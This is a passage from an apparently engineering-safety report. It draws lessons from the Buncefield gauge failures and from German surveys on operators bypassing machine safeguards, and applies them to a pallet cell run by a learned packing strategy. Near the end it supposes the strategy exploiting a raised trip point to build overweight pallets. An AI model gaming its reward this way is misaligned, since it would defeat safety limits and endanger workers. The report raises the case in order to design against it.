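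Independence did not help at Buncefield, because the gauge and the switch failed for separate reasons. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, but nobody found the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Staff also knew in April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank without it until a new one arrived in July.

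#### What applies to the pallet cell

After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal. The pin is better than a padlock because nobody has to remember to use it. In the pallet cell, the safety controller should refuse to start automatic operation while either scale is in test mode. The technician should also finish each test by sending the 985 kg load over the scales in normal operation.

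A stuck reading needs its own check. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the measured level did not match the filling data. The pallet controller can more simply require each scale to return to zero between pallets. A scale stuck at 930 kg would then stop the conveyor before the next pallet arrived.

These faults are unrelated to machine learning. A learned strategy cannot leave a padlock off, and a disabled scale would be just as dangerous with an ordinary packing program. Pressure on spare capacity, however, can arise in both cases. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days, and supervisors used the alarms to control filling, sometimes letting the level rise past the highest alarm when space was short. An optimised loading strategy likewise uses up the margin that once kept loads from reaching the final limit. The supervisors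 felt the pressure and one of them asked for a backup switch, whereas the people in the pallet cell may not notice that the loads have become heavier.

### People who bypass a device that stops them too often

Operators sometimes disable protective devices deliberately. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) investigated how often this happens in German metalworking companies and why. One questionnaire was completed by 940 safety inspectors, company safety specialists and other people on training courses. Inspectors completed another for each of 202 machines on which they had found or been told about a bypassed device.

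The 940 respondents estimated that people permanently or temporarily bypassed just under 37 per cent of protective devices, according to the full German text from DGUV. This is an opinion rather than a count, and the company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. The 202 machines cannot provide a better estimate because the inspectors included only machines with a bypassed device. They are more useful for finding out what bypassing involves:

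- It took an average of about 12 minutes, and about three-quarters of the cases required no special tool or key.
- 58 per cent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so the problem was not confined to old equipment.
- When people bypassed a device for a particular task, they left it bypassed for automatic operation in more than two-thirds of cases.
- On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.23 on average, but operators rated it at only 2.53.

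The machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though bypassing did not necessarily cause every one. In the general questionnaire, about 43 per cent of the reasons given concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform or higher output.

#### Has it improved?

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that people defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on 17.2 per cent. This estimate is not directly comparable with the older figure of 37 per cent, which concerned devices in metalworking rather than machines in all industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the newer estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Most respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the previous decade.

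The survey reached people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The accident estimates are also uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates that bypassed devices cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

Managers' tolerance of bypassing seems to make a difference. Where managers tolerated it at least sometimes, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. They also reported accidents from bypassing about twice as often (36.8 per cent against 17.9 per cent). Companies that tolerate bypassing may be careless in other ways too, so this does not prove that tolerance alone caused the accidents.

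#### Why more trips could mean more bypassing

In the newer survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as the tasks that most often led to bypassing. Each overweight pallet creates such a task, so a strategy that causes more trips probably gives operators more reason to bypass the scale. However, the survey did not cover how often a device had stopped the machine before somebody bypassed it.

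If clearing a trip takes eight minutes, nine trips a year take little more than an hour in total, and 180 take 24 hours. A bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up saves time overall from the second trip onwards, which comes after nearly three months at the lower rate and after four days at the higher one. Bypassing a safety controller may take longer than bypassing a door switch, but the incentive to do it still grows with the number of trips.

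How often people defeat a safety device also depends on its type. In the newer survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers, which generally get in the way less. A scale that stops the line every few weeks is more like a light barrier, but if it stops the line every day, it may annoy people as much as a guard door they have to keep opening.

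Frequent demands on a safety function can lead somebody to raise its trip point to avoid them, which is a reason to limit the demand rate even when the PFH calculation does not include it. A weight function that meets PL d with 180 demands a year can still fail because its trip point has been raised.

#### Removing the incentive

People often bypass safeguards because a machine offers no safe way to set it up or find a fault, according to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a method for finding incentives to bypass. Users rate each incentive as slight or significant, rank the machines accordingly and deal with the significant incentives first. Possible remedies include special operating modes and enabling devices.

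For the pallet cell, this assessment should include how many trips occur and how long they take to clear. Engineers should repeat it after retraining, because an unchanged scale that was acceptable under the old strategy can become a nuisance under the new one.

Bypassing could also change how the strategy behaves, whereas an ordinary program would keep building the same pallets as before. Suppose the strategy keeps learning in operation and avoids heavy pallets only because trips reduce its reward. If an operator raises the trip point to 1,100 kg, the penalties disappear and the strategy learns that heavier pallets no longer reduce its reward. Filling 85 per cent of the two cubic metres with goods that weigh 600 kg per cubic metre would then produce a pallet of 1,045 kg, which is more than the rack can hold.

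The developers can prevent this by forbidding plans above the cap instead of relying on a penalty. If they also want a penalty, they can base it on the measured weight, which stays correct when somebody changes only the trip point.
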